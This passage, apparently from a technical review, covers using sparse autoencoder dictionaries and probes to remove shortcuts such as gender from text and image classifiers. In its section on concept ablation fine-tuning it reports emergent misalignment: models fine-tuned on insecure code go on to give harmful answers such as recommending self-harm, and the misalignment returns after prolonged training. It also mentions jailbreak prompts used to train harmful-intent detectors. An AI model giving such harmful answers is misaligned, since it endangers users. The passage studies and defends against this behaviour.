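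The researchers had planned to run SHIFT on neurons, with a person reading each one, but they abandoned this because almost none of the neurons made sense. One was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. Nobody could tell whether such a neuron was about gender or profession. Volunteers from a community of machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable the units were on a scale from 0 to 100. The most influential features for this task averaged 81.5, and the most influential neurons averaged 36.0. SHIFT requires a person to judge each unit, and this comparison is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a dictionary helps them do so.

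### Retraining on the biased labels

Retraining could have undone the repair. Gender still perfectly predicts the label in the training data, so the new logistic regression could have relied on gender again if the ablated activations still contained an easily usable trace of it. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%.

Other repairs have failed this kind of test. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) fine-tuned a language model on the biographies after altering them in various ways to reduce gender bias. It then froze the language model and retrained only the last layer on the original, biased data. Bias came back in every case, but least where the training texts had no explicit gender words. The researchers called the repair mostly cosmetic where they had balanced the data by leaving out some biographies. The test is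 easier for SHIFT in one respect, because its ablations stay in place during retraining, whereas these repairs could last only through changes to the model's weights.

SHIFT also worked on Gemma 2 2B, a much larger open model, but there it needed the retraining. The researchers found 46 influential features and ablated 43. Ablation raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, well short of the 86.7% from concept bottleneck probing. Retraining then raised it to 92.9%, close to the oracle's 93.1%. The formulas suggest that before retraining, the classifier had stopped using gender but was predicting one of the two professions far too often. Gender accuracy was already down to 51.5%, but to be consistent with the other figures, profession accuracy must have been 50% in one of the mismatched groups and about 99% in the other. Refitting the last layer can correct this imbalance, even with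 biased labels.

### How much of the work single words do

These results are good, but they may be due more to the biographies than to the dictionaries. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed vector, its embedding. The model has not combined any words at that point, so a feature of the embedding can depend only on which token it is. Ablating a "she" feature there is nearly the same as deleting the word "she".

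Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, a paper that turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark, repeated the Pythia experiment with ablations in different parts of the network:

| Where they ablated features | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
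| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layer 4 only, with one newer dictionary | 90% |

Ablating features in the embedding alone gave nearly all of the improvement. A later replication found that 10 of the original 55 features were in the embedding, where features can only represent individual tokens. Ablating only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for the full set. Ablating the other 45, which could in principle represent something more abstract, gave only 84% and 58.5%.

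If ablating word features works, deleting the words should work too. The replication removed pronouns, possessives and titles like "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on the same fully confounded set. With activations from layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% in its worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining but requires no dictionary and no one to read features.

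The result depends heavily on the choice of layer. On layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put their classifier, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. This is plausibly because later layers infer gender from what is left, such as first names, but the replication did not test this. Anyone who had only the confounded biographies would also have had trouble knowing that layer 1 was the better choice, because seeing the difference requires some biographies of female professors and male nurses. And an auditor repairing an existing classifier may not be able to move it to another layer. SHIFT was therefore better when both methods used the same layer, but a developer who only needed a fair profession classifier could have built one on layer 1 by deleting a dozen words.

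The task may not need a language model, since words like "hospital" and "university" are mostly enough to tell nurses from professors. A probe trained on unbiased data reached 89% accuracy using a different model's embeddings, averaged over each biography so that word order was lost. A probe trained on the confounded data after word deletion reached 92.7%, though it presumably beat the unbiased probe by luck, since this was a single run.

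### What the word-deletion result undermines

In the replication, SHIFT's ablations left too little gender information for retraining to recover, and they didn't destroy the information about profession. But this dataset can't be used to argue that dictionaries are worth the effort. A method that needs 16 trained autoencoders and an afternoon of reading should beat a short list of banned words on some dataset, and it doesn't clearly do so on this one.

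SHIFT may still work on shortcuts too subtle for word deletion, but this experiment gives little reason to believe so. If SHIFT succeeded on the biographies because it amounted to deleting words, it could be expected to fail in the same places as word deletion.

The best evidence against this worry comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who got 90% with a single dictionary at layer 4, more than with the 16 original dictionaries together. The dictionary was a newer type called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising their total strength. By layer 4 the model has mixed information between words, so the ablation had to remove gender from activations that already combined it with other things. This is still weak evidence, because a feature in a late layer can be little more than a pronoun detector, as were many of the features that Marks and colleagues found.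 To settle the matter, we would need a task on which word deletion fails.

### Whether an auditor would have known which words to delete

Even after the replication, SHIFT keeps one advantage over word deletion, which requires someone to know already that gender is the problem. SHIFT lists what the classifier is using, and the list includes gender.

The advantage is small in this case. Anyone who read twenty of the training biographies would notice that every professor was "he" and every nurse was "she". A count of the words that differ most between the two classes would almost certainly put the pronouns near the top, next to words about nursing and universities. Gender is also among the first things people check for in a classifier of job biographies, so an auditor who didn't suspect it beforehand would probably have suspected it within minutes.

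Even someone who knows that gender is the problem may not know every word to delete. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. These were right 65.5% of the time with simple word lists and 68.2% with a neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. The words that gave gender away included "women", "husband" and "mother". Without the pronouns, their occupation classifier also put more weight on "women", much as Kuhn's image classifier switched to another shortcut when the first was gone.

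De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible. They suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation, so some of the remaining gender cues may not depend on particular words. Deleting the words on their list removed most of the bias between nursing and university teaching because those jobs are so different that, without pronouns, words about work are the easiest cue for a classifier to use. The remaining gender cues could matter more for surgeons and physicians, whose biographies share much of their vocabulary.

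They also needed gender labels to find the leftover words. An auditor who did not suspect gender would have had no reason to train a gender classifier. A dictionary could help because it groups related words without being given the category. The feature that was active on female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née" covers terms that someone listing pronouns could easily forget.

Reading the model also shows which of the available cues the classifier uses, which reading the data can't. When labels are fully confounded, this can depend on details of training that seem unrelated to gender. Marks and colleagues' classifier on Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on gender, with 81.9% accuracy on gender and 67.7% on profession. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the same model and the same two groups, but theirs relied mainly on profession, with 64% accuracy on gender and 86% on profession.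 They report that changing the batch size alone (the number of examples processed at each training step) changed how much the classifier used gender. A word count would have flagged both classifiers equally, although one needed repair much more than the other.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured reliance directly, without a dictionary, by swapping the gendered words in each biography, so that "she" became "he" and so on, and counting how many predictions changed. For their three classifiers, trained on all 28 occupations, between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed. This is probably the better test once somebody has identified the cue, but a ranked list of features is useful before then, when nobody knows what to swap.

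Marks and colleagues did not test that situation. They describe SHIFT as working without advance knowledge of the unintended signal, and none of its four steps requires any. But the people who read the 67 features had chosen gender as the shortcut themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge would very likely have noticed it too, because 55 of the 67 features were marked as irrelevant and many of those were plainly about pronouns and names. A shortcut that accounted for only three of the 67 features, with vague descriptions, would be a much harder test. The researchers also acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

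Deciding that a feature is irrelevant also requires a clear idea of the task. Karvonen and colleagues reversed the roles for their Gemma classifier, ablating the features for *profession* to make it better at predicting gender, and gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83%. A feature that responds to "nurse" is thus the intended cue in one experiment and is removed in the other. The choice is easy when the two concepts are as distinct as gender and profession. It would be harder for a feature that responds to warm descriptions of caring for patients, which could reflect nursing or the way people write about women.

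The separation also depends on the dictionary's training data. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on about two billion tokens of general text from the Pile, in which women do many kinds of jobs. Had they trained it only on the confounded biographies, the sparsity penalty could have led it to merge gender and profession into one feature. Suppose that an activation contains "female" with strength 3 and "nurse" with strength 4, in perpendicular directions, and that the two always occur together in that proportion. Two separate features have a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single "female nurse" feature pointing between them has a strength of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Because the penalty grows with total strength, training would favour the merged feature, and ablating it would remove the profession along with the gender. SHIFT doesn't need labelled counterexamples, but its dictionary still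 has to be trained on text in which the shortcut and the intended cue sometimes occur separately.

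## Harder tests and simpler methods

The biographies of professors and nurses are a single, fairly easy test. Researchers have since extended it to a benchmark with more professions and another kind of text. They have also used dictionaries to stop a language model from learning an unwanted concept, and compared dictionaries with linear probes, which require far less compute and usually detect a named concept better.

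### Scoring a dictionary by what it can remove

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a test called spurious correlation removal among its eight measurements. The test uses four pairs of professions from the biographies, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the shortcut. It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as software and electronics, with sentiment (whether the review is positive) as the shortcut. In all eight pairs, the training labels are fully confounded with the shortcut.

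The test runs SHIFT without a person:

1. Train a linear classifier on the confounded examples.
2. Train a second probe to predict the shortcut, such as gender.
3. Rank the dictionary's features by how much they contribute to the second probe.
4. Set the top features to zero (20 of them in the main results) and measure the first classifier's accuracy on a balanced set.

The ranking in step 3 uses a quantity called probe attribution, which an earlier paper by Karvonen and colleagues defines as

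attribution = (feature's direction · probe's weights) × (average strength with the concept − average strength without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gender probe has weights (2, 1). A pronoun feature has direction (1, 0), with an average strength of 2.5 in biographies of women and 0.5 in biographies of men. The dot product of its direction and the probe's weights is 2, and the difference in average strength is also 2, so its attribution is 2 × 2 = 4. A feature for full stops with the same direction but equal average strength in both groups would have an attribution of 0.

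The benchmark then computes

removal score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means the repaired classifier matches the oracle, which had the correct labels, and a score of 0 means ablation had no effect. SHIFT's score on the biographies before retraining is (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

Step 2 makes this test different from an audit because someone must already know that gender is the shortcut and supply gender labels. A high score therefore means that the dictionary keeps gender and profession in separate features, but not that anyone reading those features would have discovered the problem.

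The earlier paper also tried a version closer to an audit. It picked the features that most affected the confounded classifier and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how related each feature was to each concept from 0 to 4, based on the five passages that activated the feature most and the five tokens it promoted most. It then ablated the features that Claude judged unrelated to profession.

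Scores before and after the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so dictionaries rank in roughly the same order with or without the filter. That is useful to someone choosing a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the judge could replace a careful reader. After the researchers adjusted the judge's prompt using 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two raters would agree on half the features by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree on 72%. The judge also tended to give a 0 to features that were related to a concept. In an audit, this mistake would delete legitimate evidence about a person's profession.

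### Which dictionaries separate concepts best

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types for SAEBench. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka autoencoder had the best removal scores. It learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the smallest has to describe the activation with broad features. The standard type, which penalizes the total strength of its features, scored worst. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other types, so a developer can't choose a dictionary for removal by its reconstruction error. Their advantage didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

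As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, their descriptions became more accurate, but removal scores fell for most types other than Matryoshka. The researchers suspect the cause is feature splitting, in which a large dictionary replaces one broad feature with many narrow ones. If a dictionary has dozens of features for different uses of "she" and "her", ablating 20 of them leaves many behind. But the limit on how many features were ablated can't be the whole explanation, because most types still got worse with size when the researchers ablated more.

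A dictionary can also lack features that the method needs. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cut the Pythia-70M dictionaries for the biographies task to an eighth of their size. With these smaller dictionaries, profession accuracy after ablation was only 80.5% (a removal score of 0.60), and accuracy in the worst group was 48.6%. Retraining the classifier on the confounded labels had raised its overall accuracy with the full dictionaries, but it did not with the smaller ones.

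They could repair most of this damage without knowing the shortcut. They used five biographies as a search query to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, then trained the dictionaries further on it. The small dictionaries then reached 89.6%. Full-size dictionaries with the same extra training reached 90.2%, a removal score of 0.91, with 88.5% in the worst group.

Muhamed and colleagues compare that last figure with 76.0% for general dictionaries, but the comparison may not be fair. They used the balanced set to choose which features to ablate, which SHIFT doesn't allow. Their figures for the general dictionaries are identical to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgement. Part of the 12.5-point gain may therefore come from the extra labels. After retraining, the gap shrinks to half a point.

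Two papers from 2026 report smaller improvements. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-70M. Their better method, boosting, trains each new dictionary on the error left by the previous ones. On professors and nurses, its removal score was 0.066, compared with 0.047 for one larger dictionary with the same total number of features. A score of 0.066 means that ablation closed less than 7% of the gap to the oracle. Boosting also scored higher on the other three profession pairs, but the confidence intervals overlapped on all four. Pooling eight dictionaries that had started from different random weights did worse, at 0.021, probably because the pool contained several copies of each gender feature and ablating 20 features didn't remove them all.

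*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) addresses a mismatch inside the autoencoder. Each feature has one direction for reading its strength from the activation and another for writing it back. The method forces the dot product of the two directions to equal 1. Ignoring biases, if an activation consists of a single feature with strength 3, the encoder then reads exactly 3. With 65,000 features, this improved removal scores on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, it improved scores only when more than about 110 features were active at a time. It made them slightly worse when fewer were active, which is the range where people usually find features easiest to interpret.

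### Keeping a concept out during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier after it has learned a shortcut. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) tries to prevent a language model from learning one during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. The paper that introduced it, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), assumes that the developer can't change the training data and has no examples of the situations in which the model will go wrong. The method has three steps:

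1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, using either the training data or a fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts.
2. Read the text that activates each direction and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations.

The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA takes much less compute than training a dictionary, but it does not favor directions that people can interpret.

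For a direction v of length 1, removal means replacing each activation x with

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Projecting out a feature's direction is more drastic than ablating the feature, because it also removes whatever else the network stored in that direction. In the toy X-ray network from the first section, the activation was (3.1, 1.4) and the drain feature had direction (1, 0) and strength 2.0. Ablating the feature left (1.1, 1.4), while projecting out its direction leaves (0, 1.4). The direction is unavailable throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without it.

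Two of the three test tasks had fully confounded labels. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in the training data that pronoun always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In the other, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once, on topics such as sports, sentiment and grammar, and had to answer one and ignore the other. During training, the model could always get the right answer from the question it was supposed to ignore.

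The researchers then tested the models on data with the correlation reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of question topics. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoder features worked better than principal components on both tasks. CAFT failed when the two questions were about subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find features that separated the two topics. Most of the successful cases, like the biographies, involved concepts that are easy to tell apart.

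The third task involved emergent misalignment, in which language models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by recommending self-harm. CAFT reduced the number of misaligned answers about tenfold, while the models still learned to write insecure code. Some of the directions that the researchers removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets.

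Here principal components worked better than sparse autoencoder features, perhaps because a general tendency towards harmful answers is spread over many features, while gender and sport each have a few dedicated ones. With PCA, misaligned answers fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, so the paper's most striking result is not evidence for sparse dictionaries in particular.

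The insecure code experiment is better evidence that reading the directions helps, because directions that a person had selected reduced misalignment more than random ones or the top-ranked ones. The researchers also checked whether CAFT worked just by making the models learn less. Models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code.

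The people choosing the directions didn't need examples of the bad answers, but they knew about emergent misalignment and so knew roughly what kind of answer to worry about. A direction active on violent text would have looked suspicious to them. The researchers also say that when examples of good behaviour are available, training on them would probably fix emergent misalignment more effectively.

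Later work supports the idea that internal directions drive this behaviour, and shows a way for the repair to fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting out a small set of directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%. The chosen directions overlapped with one for behaving like an assistant, so the projection might simply have damaged the model's normal behaviour. However, it still brought the rate to 0.0% after the researchers removed that overlap from the directions.

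*BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes a milder approach, discouraging the model from strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data. But the misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A developer who blocks a shortcut and then trains for longer would need to test for it again.

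### Probes against dictionaries

In 2025, two research groups found that ordinary probes usually did as well as or better than classifiers built on a few dictionary features. Both groups were testing whether such classifiers would ignore accidental patterns in the training data, as they might if the dictionary divides activations into meaningful concepts.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their main experiments used one layer of Gemma 2 9B and the activation at the last token of each text. For the dictionary probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those features. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural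 networks, used the raw activations.

They wanted to know whether dictionary probes would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, first choosing from only the ordinary methods and then with dictionary probes included. Suppose the ordinary probe scores 0.90 on the test and the dictionary probe 0.92, but the ordinary probe did better in validation. A real user would have chosen the ordinary probe, so the recorded score is 0.90 with or without dictionary probes.

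| Condition | Range tested | Effect of dictionary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with changes such as translation | Often worse |

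The last two rows compare a dictionary probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

A single feature detected whether English texts mentioned a living room with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature's automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms", but the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who trusted the description and ablated the feature could leave the same cue in place for French text.

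Dictionary probes looked better when they could use every token. Taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text raised their win rate against last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the ordinary method use every token, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the dictionary probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. They also compared eight autoencoder designs and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

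Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one practical task in more depth, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Their 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as requests to count the words in that text. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless requests.

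An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a probe trained on the dictionary's full reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost some information about harmful intent.

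The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this probing result. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other groups, known defects such as feature absorption, and the shortage of convincing cases in which dictionaries beat simpler methods.

### Whether the probe tests were fair

Marks, who led the biographies experiment, objected that these comparisons test the wrong claim. They test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect that, even with a dictionary that split activations perfectly into human concepts. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels' summary of their work gave a concrete example. A model may not represent "this sentence follows from that one" as a single direction, in which case a perfect dictionary would have no feature for it, but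 an ordinary probe could still combine hundreds of weakly related signals.

This objection is convincing as a defence of dictionaries as descriptions of a model, but less so when the goal is to catch a particular kind of bad behaviour. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap on that task counts against dictionaries whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary failed to find it.

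The commenter also pointed out that Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer where ordinary probes did best on average and used it for every task. The person who replied conceded that this favours probes somewhat but doubted that it made much difference.

Marks suggested a fairer test, in which a person reads the features and excludes those that look irrelevant, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of the tasks with shifted test data. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This improved the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The shift had lowered the AUROC by much more than that, so shortcuts among the features were not the main problem. But these datasets were not built around a strong shortcut, so removing shortcuts had little room to help.

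### Concepts with and without a name

These results suggest that a linear probe is a better choice than a dictionary when an auditor can name a concept and collect good examples of it. The probe takes fewer resources and was more reliable at detecting harmful intent.

Sometimes an auditor can name the concept but can't get examples that isolate it, for example because the labels are fully confounded. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this. For Marks, the impressive part of SHIFT was that it removed gender without labelled data that isolated it, and Marks is not sure that interpretability helped to discover the shortcut. Marks also accepts that the success of word deletion on the biographies weakens the evidence that SHIFT would work on harder shortcuts.

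Another reader doubted that the situation would arise in practice, since a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. This is true for the biographies, because anyone could find some female professors. Marks gives the harder example of distinguishing a model that answers with what it believes to be true from one that answers with what the human labeler believes. The two give the same answer whenever the model and the labeler agree. When they disagree, the labeler is mistaken and so can't supply the correct label.

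In both probing projects, dictionaries were most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody had thought of. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A feature that responded mainly to full stops had an AUROC of 0.82, which made no sense as a sign of authorship. When the researchers checked the data, they found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training their final probes, so the near-perfect performance of the ordinary probe was partly due to a dictionary.

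Nobody planted these shortcuts, so they are better evidence than the biographies that a dictionary can help discover shortcuts. But they are shortcuts in datasets, and a given classifier may not rely on them. Smith and colleagues note that the dictionary need not belong to the model a developer plans to train, since the purpose is to inspect the data.

A probe can also reveal a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile and found that it responded most to punctuation, which would have revealed the shortcut. Marks points out that this makes the probe an interpretability tool as well, because someone has to examine what its direction responds to. The result still weakens the case for needing a dictionary.

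The comparison relies partly on hindsight, since the researchers ran this check only after a dictionary had shown them the full stops. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that the problems were considerably easier to find with a dictionary and the existing websites for browsing features. They also expect the probe method to miss some shortcuts. A probe has only one direction, so the text that activates it most will mainly reflect its strongest cue, while a dictionary can list the second and third cues separately. They suggest that dictionaries might do better when people have little time to investigate a dataset, but their experiments did not test this.

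## Controlled tests on image classifiers

Image classifiers are a better test of feature dictionaries than the biographies of nurses and professors, where deleting a short list of words worked nearly as well. A visual shortcut, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, can't be removed by deleting words. Researchers have tried dictionary repairs on photographs and medical images, mostly for shortcuts already identified. The studies differ in how much the auditor has to know about the shortcut, from a label on every training image to nothing.

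### With pictures labelled for the shortcut

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, repaired two standard image networks, AlexNet and the newer ResNet50, using Waterbirds and skin-lesion photographs from the public ISIC archive. Half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage next to them, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did. A network that classifies lesions as benign because of the bandage will miss cancers that have one next to them, so malignant lesions with bandages are the worst group.

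The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each network's second-to-last layer. They then computed the correlation between each feature's strength and the presence of the shortcut, using a few labelled pictures from each of the four combinations of label and shortcut. They zeroed the 1% of features with the highest correlations, rebuilt the activation from the rest, and passed it to the network's last layer, leaving the network itself unchanged.

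The four groups should be equal in size because otherwise this rule can mute a feature the classifier ought to use. If a dataset has as many waterbirds as landbirds, and 95% of the birds are on the matching background, a feature that detects waterbirds perfectly has a correlation of 0.9 with water backgrounds, so the rule would mute it. With equal groups, the correlation is zero. Pictures from a single class also work, because the label doesn't vary. Labelling only benign lesions, with and without bandages, gave results that were almost as good. That would help a hospital that has no pictures of malignant lesions with bandages, but it wouldn't help with fully confounded labels, where no class contains both kinds of picture.

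The table compares muting with two older repairs that use the same labels. Subsampling trains on equal numbers of pictures from each group, and last-layer retraining refits only the final layer on balanced data. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, with 25 or 200 labelled pictures per group:

| Network and data | Original | Muting (25 / 200) | Subsampling (25 / 200) | Last-layer retraining (25 / 200) |
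|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 | 27.7 / 58.1 | 20.6 / 73.0 |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.6 | 59.0 / 76.2 | 78.4 / 83.4 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 52.8 / 58.9 | 45.2 / 66.5 | 47.0 / 66.1 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 / 50.3 | 53.1 / 72.1 | 58.4 / 57.0 |

On ResNet50, muting worked very well with only 100 labelled pictures in total, and more labels hardly helped. It worked much less well on AlexNet, where it did worse than both older methods on Waterbirds at every number of labels, and on skin lesions with 100 or more labels per group. Each test group had 100 pictures, so sampling error alone could throw off an accuracy near 75% by about 8 points, but the ResNet50 gain on skin lesions is far larger than that.

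Ahsan and colleagues also varied how many features they muted. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly level until they had muted more than 70% of the dictionary. They take this as evidence that the dictionary separates the shortcut from the intended cues, and point out that the percentage doesn't need tuning.

Accuracy is about the same whether 2% or 60% of the features are muted, so an auditor can't use it to identify which features carry the shortcut. This plateau may arise because a sparsity penalty can leave many features that are almost never active, and muting those changes nothing. The plateau would be better evidence of clean separation if it also appeared when counting only the features that are regularly active.

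### Whether neurons would do

Ahsan and colleagues justify the dictionary by saying that muting individual neurons would be catastrophic for performance. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, had tried something similar on a smaller network, ResNet18, and it barely improved accuracy but did not reduce it. They made a heatmap for each neuron showing which part of the picture it responded to, and measured what share of the heatmap fell on the coloured patch beside the skin lesion. They then disconnected the neurons for which this share averaged more than 70%. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to 40%, and average accuracy rose from 84% to 85%.

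The gain was probably small because many other neurons also encoded the shortcut. Neurons with middling scores responded to the patch in some pictures and to the lesion in others, so disconnecting them would also have removed legitimate evidence. In vision transformers, Le and colleagues had more trouble finding neurons that encoded only the shortcut.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared features and neurons directly. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by checking which caption, such as "a photo of a waterbird", matches it best. The researchers trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on each layer and ablated every feature for which

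average strength with the cue > average strength without the cue + τ

They chose the threshold τ on validation data, separately for each layer. In a strict version, they looked for the threshold with the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, they prioritized the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. The rule requires a shortcut label for every training picture, so it needs much more information than muting with 100 labelled pictures.

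The gains were still small. On celebrity faces, with blond hair as a shortcut for gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% under the strict version and to 86.7% under the relaxed one. On Waterbirds, it rose from 22.4% to 24.6% under the strict version and to 36.6% under the relaxed one. Ablating neurons chosen by the same rule raised worst-group accuracy to at most 80.6% on faces and did not improve it on Waterbirds. Ablating random features had almost no effect on either dataset.

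These are also the best results from many combinations of layer and dictionary, nearly 60 for the faces. The worst-group figures for faces are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group had 180 pictures. The strict version's gain would then be six more correct answers. On Waterbirds, the strict version did not improve worst-group accuracy in seven of the twelve layers.

The same approach worked better against written words. If somebody writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP often classifies the photograph as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues ablated 495 features that responded to such writing, and accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points. A defence trained for this attack reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. A dictionary probably needs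 many more features to represent "water background", which covers anything from a pond to an ocean, than to represent writing, which is compact and looks much the same everywhere.

### With one picture and a person to read it

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, needed only one picture per class. They trained a dictionary for every layer of a vision transformer and estimated how strongly each feature affected the class score through features in the next layer:

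importance of a link = (change in score per unit of the later feature) × (change in the later feature per unit of the earlier one) × (earlier feature's strength − its median)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graffiti feature has strength 3 and a median of 0. Each unit of graffiti raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of "freight car" raises the class score by 2. The importance of the link between the two features is then 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 3. The search starts with the three most important features in the last layer, finds the three features in the previous layer that affect them most, and continues back to the first layer. The result is small enough for a person to read.

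In a picture of a freight car, the final "freight car" feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature and the shortcut feature they found in each of six other ImageNet classes. They measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the shortcut. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all of a class's training pictures reached 0.917, so ablating one feature per class gave about four-fifths of that method's improvement.

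As in Kuhn's watermark experiment, the researchers knew what they should find. Another team had already reported shortcuts in all seven classes, and Kim and colleagues chose pictures that contained them. Someone without this knowledge would probably still have noticed graffiti in a list of three features for a freight car. Choosing the picture would be harder, because the graffiti feature would not appear in the analysis of a freight car without graffiti. An auditor would therefore have to read results for many pictures of every class.

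### Without shortcut labels

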